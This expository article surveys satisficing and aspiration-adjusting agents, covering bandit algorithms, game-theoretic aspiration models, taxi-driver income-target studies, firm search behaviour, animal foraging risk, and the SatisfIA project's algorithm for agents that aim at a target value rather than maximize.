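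The agent in Selten's theory stops when it can't raise any goal by another step without lowering a different one, not when it reaches a comfortable level. It is therefore hardly restrained, even though it has no utility function and Selten presents the theory as one of behavior that doesn't optimize.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory in two computer simulations. Participants ran a monopoly for fifty periods, or a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. They could choose their own goals, and in more than 90 percent of periods they finished with more than one. The theory predicts that people raise exactly one goal at a time when they can, lower exactly one when their target is infeasible, and otherwise go ahead with the plan. These predictions did well, even after a correction for how many of the possible changes they allowed. But the software prompted participants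 to set targets of this kind and showed them which were feasible, so people without such help may behave differently.

In the second simulation, some participants set their investments directly instead of stating goals. As time passed without a crisis, they took on more and more risk. Participants who had to state goals, such as the default rate they wanted to be able to survive, kept their risk steadier. Selten's explanation is that neither group had learned anything about crises from the quiet periods, but only the people who stated goals noticed this.

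Rosenfeld and Kraus, in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories*, asked whether the theory also describes the programs that people write. In their first task, 41 computer science students wrote programs to buy a television. Prices averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, each store cost 15 to visit, and a program could buy from any store it had already seen. The best rule is to stop once the lowest price so far is 789 or less, because at 789 the average saving from one more visit equals the 15 it costs. This threshold stays the same until the end, unlike the best price for Simon's house seller, who can't go back to earlier offers.

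Rosenfeld and Kraus asked 14 of the students to write the best program they could and the other 27 to write one that copied their own habits. The two groups did about equally well, with average total costs of 828 and 835, compared with 789 for the optimal rule. About 30 of the 41 programs bought at once if the price was below some threshold, and otherwise visited a fixed number of stores and took the cheapest offer. Rosenfeld and Kraus see this as settling for a lower standard.

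In the second task, 57 programs set the price and quality of a monopolist's product. Their average profit was 32 percent below the optimum. Three judges found elements of the theory in about 44 of them, mostly because they searched for a good price before they dealt with quality. But about half of these set one of the two variables by a preset formula, a case that Rosenfeld and Kraus themselves label trivial. Only about five repeatedly revised an earlier choice. The judges also disagreed, with one counting 9 programs that searched for price and then quality and another counting 23.

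So people's programs often stop at a good-enough result and handle one quantity at a time, but this is fairly weak evidence for the theory as a whole. Both tasks also had one measure of success, whereas Sauermann and Selten's theory is meant for goals that can't be combined into a single measure.

### A satisficer that finds the best option

With the right kind of moving target, an agent that only ever looks for "good enough" ends up choosing the best option almost all the time. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, proved this for an agent that chooses from the same finite list of options again and again. It knows nothing about the options except what it has received from them. It gives each one the score

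score = n × (average payoff − target),

where n is the number of times it has tried the option, and picks the highest score. An untried option scores 0. The agent therefore sticks with an option whose average is above the target, and tries something new when everything it knows has fallen short.

The target is "realistic" in that it normally moves part of the way toward the best average payoff so far. It is also "ambitious" in that the agent occasionally sets it a fixed amount above that best average. These ambitious periods never stop, but they become so rare that their share of all periods approaches zero.

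Suppose option A always pays 4, B pays 6 and C pays 9. The agent starts with a target of 3 and happens to try A first. If the target moves halfway to the best average each period, it rises to 3.5, then 3.75, and keeps approaching 4 without passing it, so A remains satisfactory. An agent that is realistic but not ambitious chooses A forever and never learns that C exists.

Now suppose the agent is ambitious in periods 10 and 100, when it sets its target 3 above the best average.

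| Period | Target | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 10 | 7 | −27 | 0 | 0 | B |
| 11 | 6.5 | −22.5 | −0.5 | 0 | C |
| 12 | 7.75 | −33.75 | −1.75 | 1.25 | C |
| 100 | 12 | −72 | −6 | −267 | B |
| 105 | 9.09 | −45.8 | −18.6 | −8.3 | C |

In period 10 the higher target makes A unsatisfactory, and within two periods the agent has found C. In period 100 C has the worst score of all, because the agent has chosen it 89 times and each of those payoffs now counts as a shortfall of 3. The agent goes back to B for five periods and loses 15 units, until the target has fallen close enough to 9 for C to have the best score again. As such episodes become rarer, the average loss per period from them approaches zero.

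A high starting target can have the same effect as later jumps in the target. If the agent starts at 30, it is dissatisfied with A and then with B, and it has tried all three options by the time the target approaches 9. But no starting target is high enough for every problem. If the options paid 400, 600 and 900, an agent that started at 30 would be satisfied with the first one it tried.

The target also has to come down. If it stays at 100, every option falls far short, and the agent keeps switching to whichever has the smallest accumulated shortfall. It picks A, B and C about 32, 33 and 34 percent of the time, which is hardly better than choosing at random.

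When payoffs are random, the result is the same, but the agent has to try each option often enough for its average payoff to be reliable. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a realistic agent will come to choose the best option almost all the time, with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired by setting the starting target high enough. If the agent also keeps having ambitious periods, the probability is exactly 1 for any starting target and any payoffs with a finite average and variance.

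The theorems don't cover how long the agent takes, and they assume that the problem stays the same and the list of options is finite. With an endless supply of untried options, an agent with a high target would keep trying new ones. The agent must also judge old payoffs by its current target. If it remembered only how disappointed it had been, a very high starting target could make it avoid the best option permanently, unless repeated ambition brought it back.

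Still, the result counts against the hope that satisficing will keep optimization pressure low. With 1,024 options, Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent would eventually exert the same 10 bits as a maximizer, even though it never tries to maximize anything.

### A target in the right place

A fixed target between the best and second-best options also leads to the best choice. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi give each option the same kind of score as Gilboa and Schmeidler, but with a target that doesn't move. Take the slot machines that win 60 and 40 percent of the time, with a target of 50 percent. On average, each play changes a machine's score by its payout rate minus the target, so the score rises by 0.1 when the program plays the better machine and falls by 0.1 when it plays the worse one. The program may start with the worse machine, but it eventually switches to the better one.

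The usual measure of performance here is "regret", the expected loss compared with playing the best machine from the start. A program with no prior knowledge of the payout rates has to keep checking machines that look worse, in case it was merely unlucky with them. Its regret therefore grows without limit, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of plays. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi show that with a target halfway between the top two machines, regret stays below a fixed amount however long the program plays. For two machines with payout rates p₁ and p₂, the bound is

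(p₁ − p₂) × (1/2 + 4σ²/(p₁ − p₂)²),

where σ² is the larger of the variances of their payouts. For rates of 60 and 40 percent, σ² is 0.24 and the bound is 4.9, so the program loses fewer than five wins in total. For rates of 51 and 49 percent, which are much harder to tell apart, the bound is about 50. The proof relies on some approximations that Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge aren't strictly rigorous, but regret stayed below the bound in their simulations.

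However, someone has to know where to set the target. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call having this information a type of "cheating", and much of the method's success depends on it. A program given the information that exactly one machine pays more than 50 percent doesn't need to look for a better one after finding it. The target can start elsewhere and move, as long as it eventually settles between the top two rates.

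If the target is too low, the agent may settle for the wrong machine. Suppose the target is 30 percent, and the agent has won 40 percent of seven plays on one machine and 60 percent of two plays on another. (The percentages come from Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's illustration and don't correspond to whole numbers of wins.) The scores are 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the agent stays with the first machine. If these are the true rates and it never leaves, it loses an average of 0.2 wins per play, or 200,000 over a million plays, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays.

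By its own standard, the agent in this example has not failed. It has no "satisficing regret", a measure some researchers use that counts only how far the average payoff of the chosen option falls below the target. Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, show that an agent can keep its expected satisficing regret below a fixed amount in a wide range of problems, as long as at least one option exceeds the target. Their method runs an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, then picks at random one of the options it tried. It tests this option a set number of times and then stays with it unless a cautious estimate of its average payoff falls below the target, in which case it starts another round.

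Earlier guarantees became weaker as the best option below the target came closer to it. This is a problem when the options form a continuous range, such as prices, because some may fall just short of the target. Feng and colleagues' guarantee depends instead on how far the best option exceeds the target. The search is therefore easy when the target is modest and becomes harder as the target approaches the maximum. If no option reaches the target, the method does about as well as the ordinary learning algorithm it is built on, so with an impossible target it goes back to trying to maximize.

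A fixed, reachable target can therefore end the search, but a series of such targets can restart it. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest giving several agents different targets and having them attempt the same task in parallel. If one succeeds and the agent with the next higher target fails, the maximum lies between the two targets, and another round can narrow the range. A single agent could also do this by halving the range each time, and ten attempts would locate a maximum between 0 and 1 to within about 0.001. Together, the attempts amount to maximization, even though each one stops when it meets its target. A manager who raises the sales quota after each good quarter, or a user who keeps asking an AI agent for a higher score, may be running the same search without intending to.

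### When several agents adjust their targets

An agent's success often depends on what other agents do, and their targets may be moving too. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues studied two such agents in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998). The agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Without reasoning about the game, each agent repeats its last action if the payoff met its target, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The targets move gradually toward the payoffs received, and occasionally a small random shock shifts them. If the targets adjust slowly enough and the shocks are rare enough, both agents cooperate most of the time in the long run.

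Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Two agents that cooperate and have targets of 2 are satisfied. If a shock raises one target to 2.2, that agent may switch to defecting and get 3. The other now gets 0, so it probably starts defecting too, and both get 1. Neither is satisfied with 1, because their targets are still near 2. They keep switching until they happen to cooperate again, which can satisfy them both. They could settle for mutual defection only if their targets fell to 1, and slow adjustment makes this unlikely. Karandikar and colleagues obtained similar results for games in which players need to coordinate.

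Agreement is harder when the players want different outcomes. In *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame*, Napel (2002) considered a proposer who can offer an equal split, which gives each player 2, or a greedy split, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1. The responder can reject the greedy offer, leaving both with nothing. Conventional game theory predicts that the proposer will make the greedy offer and the responder will accept it, since 1 is better than 0.

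Napel proved that players with slowly moving targets and rare shocks almost always avoid the outcome in which both get nothing. Whether they split the money equally or unequally depends on the shocks, and in many cases they alternate between long stretches of each. In one simulation with moderately slow targets, the players split the money equally about 62 percent of the time, split it unequally about 37 percent, and got nothing 1.5 percent.

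A player whose target adjusts slowly has an advantage in this kind of bargaining. Suppose the proposer's target is 2.8 and the responder's is 1.6, so no split satisfies both. As long as they disagree, both get nothing, and each target falls by 20 percent per round. After two rounds the proposer's target is 1.79 and the responder's is 1.02, so only the equal split would satisfy both. But if the proposer's target falls by only 10 percent per round, it is still 2.04 after three rounds. The responder's has dropped to 0.82 by then, so only the greedy split satisfies both.

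In Napel's simulations, a player also did better if it was more likely to repeat an action that had given it a payoff far below its aspiration. But if both players were stubborn in this way, they spent more time in disagreement and had less to share.

Larger and more frequent shocks to a player's target also helped that player. An upward shock makes the player dissatisfied with a poor deal, so it challenges the deal and sometimes gets a better one. A downward shock usually does no harm, because a player who is getting more than its target carries on as before, and the other player doesn't notice the chance to get more. These shocks work much like the occasional ambition of Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, except that here one player's gain usually leaves the other worse off.

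Agents can also affect each other's targets directly, as comparable firms do in Cyert and March's rule. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) modeled a large population whose members are re-paired each period to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. All members share one target, which follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff. If the target equals that average, everyone can meet it at once only if all payoffs are equal, because otherwise somebody is below average. Raising everyone's payoff doesn't change this, because the target rises too.

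## Do people and firms ease off when they reach their target?

Studies of New York taxi drivers are the best-known test of whether people stop working once they have earned enough. Most drivers lease a cab for a 12-hour shift at a fixed fee, keep the fares, and can go home early. Their hourly earnings vary from day to day, so researchers can see whether they work fewer hours on days when they earn more per hour.

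Suppose a driver aims for $200 a day. At $20 an hour he works 10 hours, and at $25 an hour he works 8. His hours equal T/W, where T is the target and W is his hourly earnings, so a 1 percent rise in W cuts his hours by about 1 percent. Economists call this a wage elasticity of −1. It is an inefficient way to earn money, because he makes $400 in 18 hours over these two days, when he could have made $410 by working 8 hours on the poor day and 10 on the good one. Standard economic theory predicts that drivers will work longer on good days, a positive elasticity, because one good day barely changes a driver's lifetime wealth but makes each hour of work that day worth more.

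### Going home at $200

Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, found the opposite, with drivers working fewer hours when their hourly earnings were higher. They used three samples of drivers' paper trip records: 70 shifts by 13 drivers, 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers, and 712 shifts by 712 drivers. A simple comparison of hours with average hourly earnings gave elasticities between −0.19 and −0.62. A more careful method gave −0.93 to −1.31 in the two larger samples and no clear effect in the smallest. The elasticity for inexperienced drivers averaged about −1, which is the value a daily earnings target implies.

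Camerer and colleagues estimated each driver's hourly earnings from what other drivers earned on the same day, because dividing a driver's own earnings by his recorded hours lets errors in the hours distort both figures. If someone misreads an 8-hour shift that earned $200 as a 10-hour shift, the shift looks both longer and worse paid than it was. Enough errors like this would produce a negative elasticity even if no driver had a target.

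The economist Henry Farber objected that this doesn't remove influences that affect all drivers at once. If driving is unpleasant one day, for example, many drivers may go home early, and the rest will easily find passengers. Hourly earnings are then high and shifts short, though nobody has reached a target. Farber also disputed that a day has a single wage, since hourly earnings vary a lot within a shift.

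Farber's *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005) examines how taxi drivers decide after each trip whether to stop for the day. A driver with a daily income target should become more likely to stop as his income accumulates, even compared with drivers who have worked equally long. Farber found that hours worked predicted stopping much better than income did. After 8.5 hours, an extra $100 raised the chance of stopping by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero in his data. But the data were too sparse to rule out a moderate effect.

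Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, then treated each driver's target as unknown and estimated it. Drivers became more likely to stop once they reached the estimated target. However, the same driver's target varied greatly from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached it, so the target helps little in predicting when he will stop.

### Five million shifts

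New York's taxis later began to record every trip electronically. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) used these records to study just over 5 million shifts by 8,802 drivers between 2009 and 2013. Like Camerer and colleagues, he estimated hourly earnings from other drivers' results, but this time the elasticities were positive, at about 0.37 for day shifts and 0.63 for night shifts. Among drivers with at least 750 shifts of one kind, about 2 percent of day drivers and 0.2 percent of night drivers had an elasticity below −0.25.

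New drivers also had positive elasticities, which grew from about 0.3 in their second week to 0.7 in their third year. Drivers who quit within a dozen shifts responded least to good days. So experience seems to make drivers better at exploiting good days, and some who are bad at it leave.

Farber also considered a target above which each extra dollar is worth less to the driver but still has some value. The driver's utility function then has a kink at the target, whereas capped utility becomes flat there. He stops exactly at the target only when hourly earnings are high enough to make reaching it worthwhile but too low to make continuing worthwhile. When earnings are very high he works past the target, and when they are very low he stops before reaching it.

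If losses weigh 1.5 times as much as gains and a driver's ordinary elasticity is 0.5, Farber's formulas imply that the driver will stop at the target when hourly earnings are between about 6 percent below and 8 percent above what he expected. Average earnings were within about 7 percent of their expected level on 90 percent of days, so drivers should have stopped at the target on most shifts. But even on the half of days closest to expectations, the elasticity was 0.38. It was 0.58 on the other days, so there may be a weak effect of the predicted kind.

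Many researchers now follow the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in assuming that the target is whatever a person recently expected to get. A driver who expects a busy Friday then has a higher target on Friday, and only surprises can make him stop early. This assumption makes the theory more plausible, but the theory can then explain less, because Farber estimates that only about an eighth of the variation in hourly earnings is a surprise.

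Farber's title refers to a popular application of the older theory, in which taxis are hard to find in the rain because drivers reach their targets sooner and go home. There were about 7 percent fewer taxis on the streets in rainy hours, but drivers weren't earning more. They had passengers about 5 percent more of the time, but slower traffic canceled out the gain. Farber thinks some drivers went home because driving in the rain is unpleasant.

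### A target for hours too

*New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (Crawford and Meng, 2011) models drivers as having two targets, one for income and one for hours. In the model, working longer than the hours target feels like a loss, just as earning less than the income target does. The paper estimates both targets from each driver's average income and hours on earlier shifts on the same day of the week, using the smaller dataset that Farber had collected for his first two papers.

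Suppose the driver's targets are $200 and 8 hours. At $30 an hour, he reaches $200 after 6 hours and 40 minutes. At $20 an hour, he has made only $160 after 8 hours. Crawford and Meng found that the target a driver reached second had more influence on when he stopped. So at $30 an hour he tends to work the full 8 hours and make $240, and at $20 an hour he tends to work 10 hours to make $200.

This would explain why some researchers found that income mattered and others, using the same data, found that it didn't. A mixture of good and bad days gives a negative elasticity overall, even though the income target matters mainly on bad days. It also means that reaching an income target isn't enough to make a driver stop. The target works more like a minimum, and something other than income, in this case hours, determines how far he goes beyond it.

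### Money that wears off

If a driver has a fixed daily target, a dollar earned in the first hour brings them as close to stopping as a dollar earned in the eighth. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, tested this on 5.8 million shifts from 2013. They compared decisions at the same point in a shift and accounted for the driver's usual habits, the time, the weather and the neighborhood where the trip ended.

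A driver who finishes a trip 8.5 hours into his shift stops work about 13.2 percent of the time. If he has earned 10 percent (about $26) more than usual, this probability rises by 3 percent, to 13.6 percent. But the effect depends strongly on when he earned the money.

| When the extra $26 came in | Rise in the chance of stopping at 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
| Hours 1 to 4 | 1 percent or less |
| Hour 5 | 4 percent |
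| Hour 6 | 5 percent |
| Hour 7 | 8 percent |
| Hour 8 | 10 percent |

Thakral and Tô's explanation is that the target moves during the shift. After each trip,

new target = θ × old target + (1 − θ) × expected total for the day,

where the expected total includes any surprises so far. This resembles Cyert and March's rule for firms, but with trips in place of years. If θ is 1, the target stays fixed all day. If θ is 0, it moves as fast as the driver's expectations, so a surprise never brings him any closer to it and he behaves as if he had no target. The best estimate is 0.84 per trip, which means the target absorbs about 40 percent of a surprise within an hour and 90 percent within four hours. A driver who unexpectedly makes an extra $26 is still about $16 closer to his target an hour later, but only about $3 closer after four hours.

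Drivers may stop after high earnings for a simpler reason than reaching a target. Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, point out that a long ride from Manhattan to Queens or the Bronx pays well but leaves the driver where passengers are scarce. The driver will probably earn little in the next hour, so one who thinks ahead may go home. They fitted a model of such drivers to 27.8 million trips from the summer of 2012. The simulated drivers were also more likely to stop after recent high earnings, even though they had no targets.

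The same model also reproduces the negative elasticities reported in 1997. Drivers take more breaks as a shift goes on, which lowers their average hourly earnings. Longer shifts therefore show lower hourly pay, which makes it look as if low pay causes drivers to work longer.

Location accounts for part of Thakral and Tô's result. Extra money in the eighth hour appeared to raise the chance of stopping by 16 percent before they adjusted for the neighborhood where a trip ended, and by 10 percent afterward. They argue that the rest is a real effect of income, because an unusually good hour tends to be followed by another good one, which should encourage a driver to continue. They also found a strong effect of recent earnings when they looked only at variation due to faster traffic nearby, though the estimates were less precise. Buchholz and colleagues find the opposite for long trips, which bring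 high earnings followed by low ones. Both findings could be right, since a driver can have a good hour without taking a long trip.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Duong, Chu and Yao (2022), in *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, studied drivers in Singapore whose passengers canceled or failed to appear, and concluded that the drivers responded as people with income targets would. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, found that many of the 257 bicycle-taxi drivers they studied in western Kenya treated the cash they needed that day as a target. Dupas and Robinson suspect that the drivers use the target to keep themselves from quitting too early, because the work is exhausting. If so, the target mainly makes drivers work harder before they reach it.

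Angrist, Caldwell and Hall's *Uber vs. Taxi* describes an experiment in Boston that let some Uber drivers pay for a lease that removed the company's commission. It estimates a labor supply elasticity of about 1.2, which is strong evidence against a fixed target. The result doesn't count against Kőszegi and Rabin's theory, because the drivers knew in advance that they would keep more of each fare and could adjust their expectations.

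New York taxi drivers mostly don't go home as soon as they reach an income target such as $200. Hours worked affect the decision much more than earnings do. The chance of stopping after a trip rises from about 2 percent at 5 hours to 28 percent after 10, and ten extra minutes of work have more than twice the effect of an extra $26 in earnings. Drivers probably do have a modest tendency to stop sooner after a recent, unexpected gain. A designer who wanted an agent to stop reliably at its target would have to build in a much stronger tendency.

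### When a firm falls short

A firm doesn't go home when it has made enough money, so researchers usually look at how much it changes. Cyert and March, whose rule for updating targets appeared earlier, proposed that firms mostly look for new ways of doing things when they have a problem. They called this "problemistic search". A manager notices that a result has fallen below its target and looks for a remedy close to the symptom, such as new advertising if sales are down. If nothing works, the search widens to other departments and bigger changes. It stops when someone finds a remedy that seems good enough, or when the target has fallen far enough to make the problem disappear. (A manager can also close the gap by misreporting the result.)

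This theory adds a trigger to Simon's sequential search, and it suggests that firms ease off once they are successful. It was widely accepted but had little evidence for thirty years. In 1993, Henrich Greve was looking at radio station data for an unrelated dissertation when he realized he could use it to test the theory, according to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020).

Greve (1998) compared the audience share of each American radio station he studied with two targets, one based on the station's own past share and the other on its competitors' shares. He measured change by whether a station switched format, for example from rock to country music. Switching is risky because the station may lose its existing listeners without attracting new ones.

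Stations were less likely to change format the better they were doing. This alone doesn't show that they had a target, because a maximizer would also consider that a station with a large audience has more to lose from a switch. Stronger evidence is that the probability of change dropped quickly as performance rose above the target but rose only slowly as performance fell below it. For example, with invented numbers, a station exactly on target might have a 10 percent chance of switching in a given year, compared with 5 percent for a station two points above the target and 12 percent for one two points below.

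In a 2003 book that includes his research on Japanese shipbuilders, Greve found a similar pattern across a wider range of changes. Successful firms quickly become less willing to change, while struggling ones become more willing only gradually. He attributes the slow response largely to inertia, since changing a firm is difficult even when everyone agrees that something is wrong.

So there is better evidence that firms relax above their targets than that they make desperate efforts below them. Firms that relax search less for alternatives, but a station that keeps its format after a good year may be working as hard as ever to attract listeners with it. In terms of optimization pressure, it has stopped looking for new plans but may still be getting everything it can out of the current one.

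There is less evidence than one might expect for the often-repeated claim that firms take more risks when they are below their targets. Audia and Greve (2006), in *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*, noted that most studies had estimated a single average effect of performance on risk-taking, without separating firms above their targets from those below. Only a few, including Greve's study of radio stations, had looked at the two groups separately and found more risk-taking below the target. Hart Posen and colleagues, in a 2018 review of research on problemistic search, pointed out that researchers usually observe only a shortfall and a later change, and assume that a search took place in between.

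### Between the target and ruin

A firm that falls behind gets closer to bankruptcy as well as further from its target, and these may call for opposite responses. James March and Zur Shapira modeled this in 1992. In their model, an agent's resources rise and fall at random, and it fails if they run out. The agent chooses how large the swings are. At any time it pays attention either to its target or to the point of ruin, which determines how much risk it takes.

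An agent that focuses on its target takes more risk the further it falls below the target, because small steps won't close a large gap. It is most cautious when it has just reached the target and could easily fall below it again. It takes more risk again when it is well above the target, since it can absorb some losses and still stay above it. An agent that focuses on ruin takes less risk as its resources shrink.

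Suppose ruin is at 0 and the target at 100. At 90, ruin is remote, and an agent that thinks about its target takes only small risks. At 20, the same agent takes large ones, because it is 80 short. But if it focuses instead on having only 20 left, it becomes very cautious. Its tally and target are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to predict what it will do. The gambler who plays boldly at roulette, by contrast, is always willing to stake his last dollar.

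The model also applies to moving targets. If the target quickly follows the agent's resources, the agent is usually close to it and therefore cautious. If the target adjusts slowly, a run of bad luck leaves the agent far below it, where it may start taking large risks. Past gains and losses therefore have more influence when the target adjusts slowly.

Audia and Greve used the distinction between the two points to explain when shipbuilders expanded their factories, which is expensive and hard to undo. Falling below the target made small firms less likely to expand. For large firms, it made no difference or made expansion more likely. This is roughly what we would expect if managers of small firms see a bad year as a threat to survival while managers of large ones see it as a problem to fix. But firm size is only an indirect sign of what managers are thinking about, and small firms may also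 expand less because they find it harder to borrow after a bad year.

The increase in risk-taking far above the target complicates the idea that success makes firms relax. Cyert and March had noticed that a successful firm accumulates "slack", meaning money and staff time that it doesn't strictly need. People in the firm can use this slack for experiments that nobody would approve in a hard year, so a firm with plenty of it may search widely even when it has no problem to solve.

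### A small bird in winter

A small bird in winter needs enough energy by nightfall to survive until morning, so its target is also the level below which it dies. In 1981 the biologist David Stephens worked out how such a bird should choose between feeding places with the same average yield.

Let R be the amount of food the bird needs by nightfall. Suppose the total it will find follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its chance of starving is then

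Φ((R − μ)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The bird wants (R − μ)/σ to be as low as possible. If it expects to find enough, R − μ is negative, and a smaller σ makes the fraction more negative. If it expects to fall short, R − μ is positive, and a larger σ brings the fraction closer to zero. So the bird should prefer the steady place when its expected energy budget is positive and the variable one when it is negative. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

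For example, the bird may need 100 units and can choose between a steady place (standard deviation 5) and a variable one (standard deviation 20).

| Expected total | Chance of starving at the steady place | Chance of starving at the variable place |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2 percent | 31 percent |
| 90 | 98 percent | 69 percent |

The rule also depends on what the bird has already eaten. A bird that expects to find 50 more units in the afternoon should choose the steady place if it has 60 units at noon and the variable one if it has 40. The bird gambles for the same reason as the roulette player. A bird with a capped utility would never prefer the variable place when the averages were equal.

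Thomas Caraco and colleagues had reported this kind of switch in 1980, in experiments with a few captive yellow-eyed juncos, a small North American songbird. One feeding station always gave the same number of seeds, while the other gave a varying number with the same average. The birds tended to prefer the constant station when they were getting food fast enough to cover their needs, and the variable one when they were hungrier and couldn't get enough. In a later experiment, Caraco and colleagues varied the birds' needs by changing the temperature. The juncos preferred the constant station at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C, when keeping warm takes more energy.

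These results made the rule famous, but it hasn't held up well as a general account of how animals choose. Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden reviewed the research in 2013 and found only weak support for it. In many experiments, animals didn't switch when their energy budget changed. Their choices depended more on whether it was the amount of food or the wait for it that varied. An earlier review by Kacelnik and Melissa Bateson found that animals usually avoid variable amounts or are indifferent to them, but strongly prefer variable delays.

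An animal can prefer variable delays without having a target. Suppose one option always gives a seed after 10 seconds, while the other gives a seed after either 2 or 18 seconds, with equal probability. Both yield one seed per 10 seconds in the long run. But if the animal calculates a rate for each seed and averages those rates, it gets (1/2 + 1/18)/2, or about 0.28 seeds per second, for the variable option and 0.1 for the constant one, so it will choose the variable option whether it is starving or full.

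## Can an agent be designed to hit a target instead of exceeding it?

Taxi drivers and firms mostly treat a target as a minimum. An agent designed to hit a target exactly has to avoid an expected overshoot as carefully as an expected shortfall. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has led about 15 part-time volunteers in a project called SatisfIA, which tries to design such agents.

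The SatisfIA project distinguishes its designs from ordinary satisficing, in which more of the measured quantity is better and the agent stops before the maximum. In SatisfIA's designs, more need not be better, since the quantity could be a person's body weight or the Earth's temperature. For example, an AI managing the climate might have the task of keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's GDP.

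### The least and the most

The project's basic algorithm handles one measure, with a single number as the target. It needs a model of the world that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what follows. The agent uses this model to work out the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each state onward. The range between them is the state's "feasibility interval". Each action also has an interval, which covers the totals the agent can still expect after taking it.

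Suppose a household robot can stay at home or go to the market to buy apples. It can walk there, which always works, or take the bus, which has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes. If the bus is late, the robot comes home with nothing. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

| Place | Action | Least expected apples | Most expected apples |
|---|---|---|---|
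| Market | buy one pack | 3 | 3 |
| Market | buy two packs | 6 | 6 |
| Home | walk | 3 | 6 |
| Home | take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Home | stay | 0 | 0 |

The figures for the bus are two-thirds of those for walking. Before the robot chooses, its interval runs from 0 to 6, and it can meet any target in this range on average.

There is an easy way to do so. The robot picks at random between two policies, one that gets as many apples as possible and one that gets as few as possible, and follows its pick to the end. The probability of picking the first is

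p = (target − least)/(most − least).

With a target of 2.5, p is 2.5/6, or 5/12. The robot then brings home six apples 5 times in 12 and none the rest of the time, which averages 2.5.

This method works whenever the target is feasible, but it would be very unsafe. If the task were to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature, the agent might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature matched the target. In a long task, choosing again at each step would make the total less extreme, but each action would still be extreme.

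### Aiming in between

SatisfIA's algorithm looks for less extreme actions. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It gives each action a target of its own. This is the current target if it lies inside the action's interval, and otherwise the nearest end of the interval.
2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower.
3. It chooses between these two at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current target.
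4. It carries out the chosen action and sees which state results.
5. It rescales. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's interval, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's interval.

Suppose the robot's overall target is 2.5 apples. Walking gets a target of 3, because the robot can't expect fewer once it walks. The bus gets 2.5 and staying gets 0. If the robot picks staying and walking as its two candidates, it must walk with probability 2.5/3, or 5/6, to average 2.5 apples. If it walks, its target at the market is 3, so it buys one pack.

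The robot could also pick the bus. The target for the bus is already 2.5, so the robot takes the bus for certain. That target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, where the interval runs from 3 to 6, its new target is also a quarter of the way up, at 3.75. It then buys a second pack a quarter of the time. If the bus is late, the only feasible target is 0. The average is 2/3 × 3.75, which is 2.5.

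| Method | No apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most or least, at random | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 3.0 |
| Bus | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.1 |
| Walk or stay | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.1 |

All three methods average 2.5 apples. They differ a lot in how far a single trip is likely to be from that average, and the guarantee doesn't cover this.

### Why the average comes out right

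The proof works backward from the end of the task, where there is nothing left to gain and the target is 0. Now take an action a that leads to state s′ with probability P(s′) and an immediate gain of g(s′). Let V₋(s′) and V₊(s′) be the least and the most the agent can expect from s′ onward, and let Q₋ and Q₊ be the ends of the action's own interval. Suppose we already know that the agent meets its target on average from every such s′. Because of the rescaling, that target is V₋(s′) + λ(V₊(s′) − V₋(s′)), where λ is the relative position of the action's target in the action's interval. The agent can therefore expect the following from action a:

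Σ P(s′) × [g(s′) + V₋(s′) + λ(V₊(s′) − V₋(s′))].

The average of g(s′) + V₋(s′) is Q₋, and the average of V₊(s′) − V₋(s′) is Q₊ − Q₋. Since λ is the same for every s′, adding λ times the second average to the first gives Q₋ + λ(Q₊ − Q₋), which is the action's target. So each action achieves its target on average, and the random choice in step 3 makes the two actions' targets average to the current target. The same argument applies one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

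The agent fixes λ before it knows the action's outcome, so it can't aim higher after bad luck or lower after good luck. This keeps the average unchanged.

The agent never uses the number of apples it has actually received. It stores only its current target, which it updates using its model. If nothing in the task is random, this gives the same result as subtracting each gain from the target. A robot with a target of 14 apples that picks 6 has a new target of 8 under either method. If the task involves chance, the new targets can differ.

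### Subtracting each gain

The more obvious method is the hard update, which subtracts each reward from the target. The remaining target is the "stock" of Ávila Pires and colleagues with the opposite sign.

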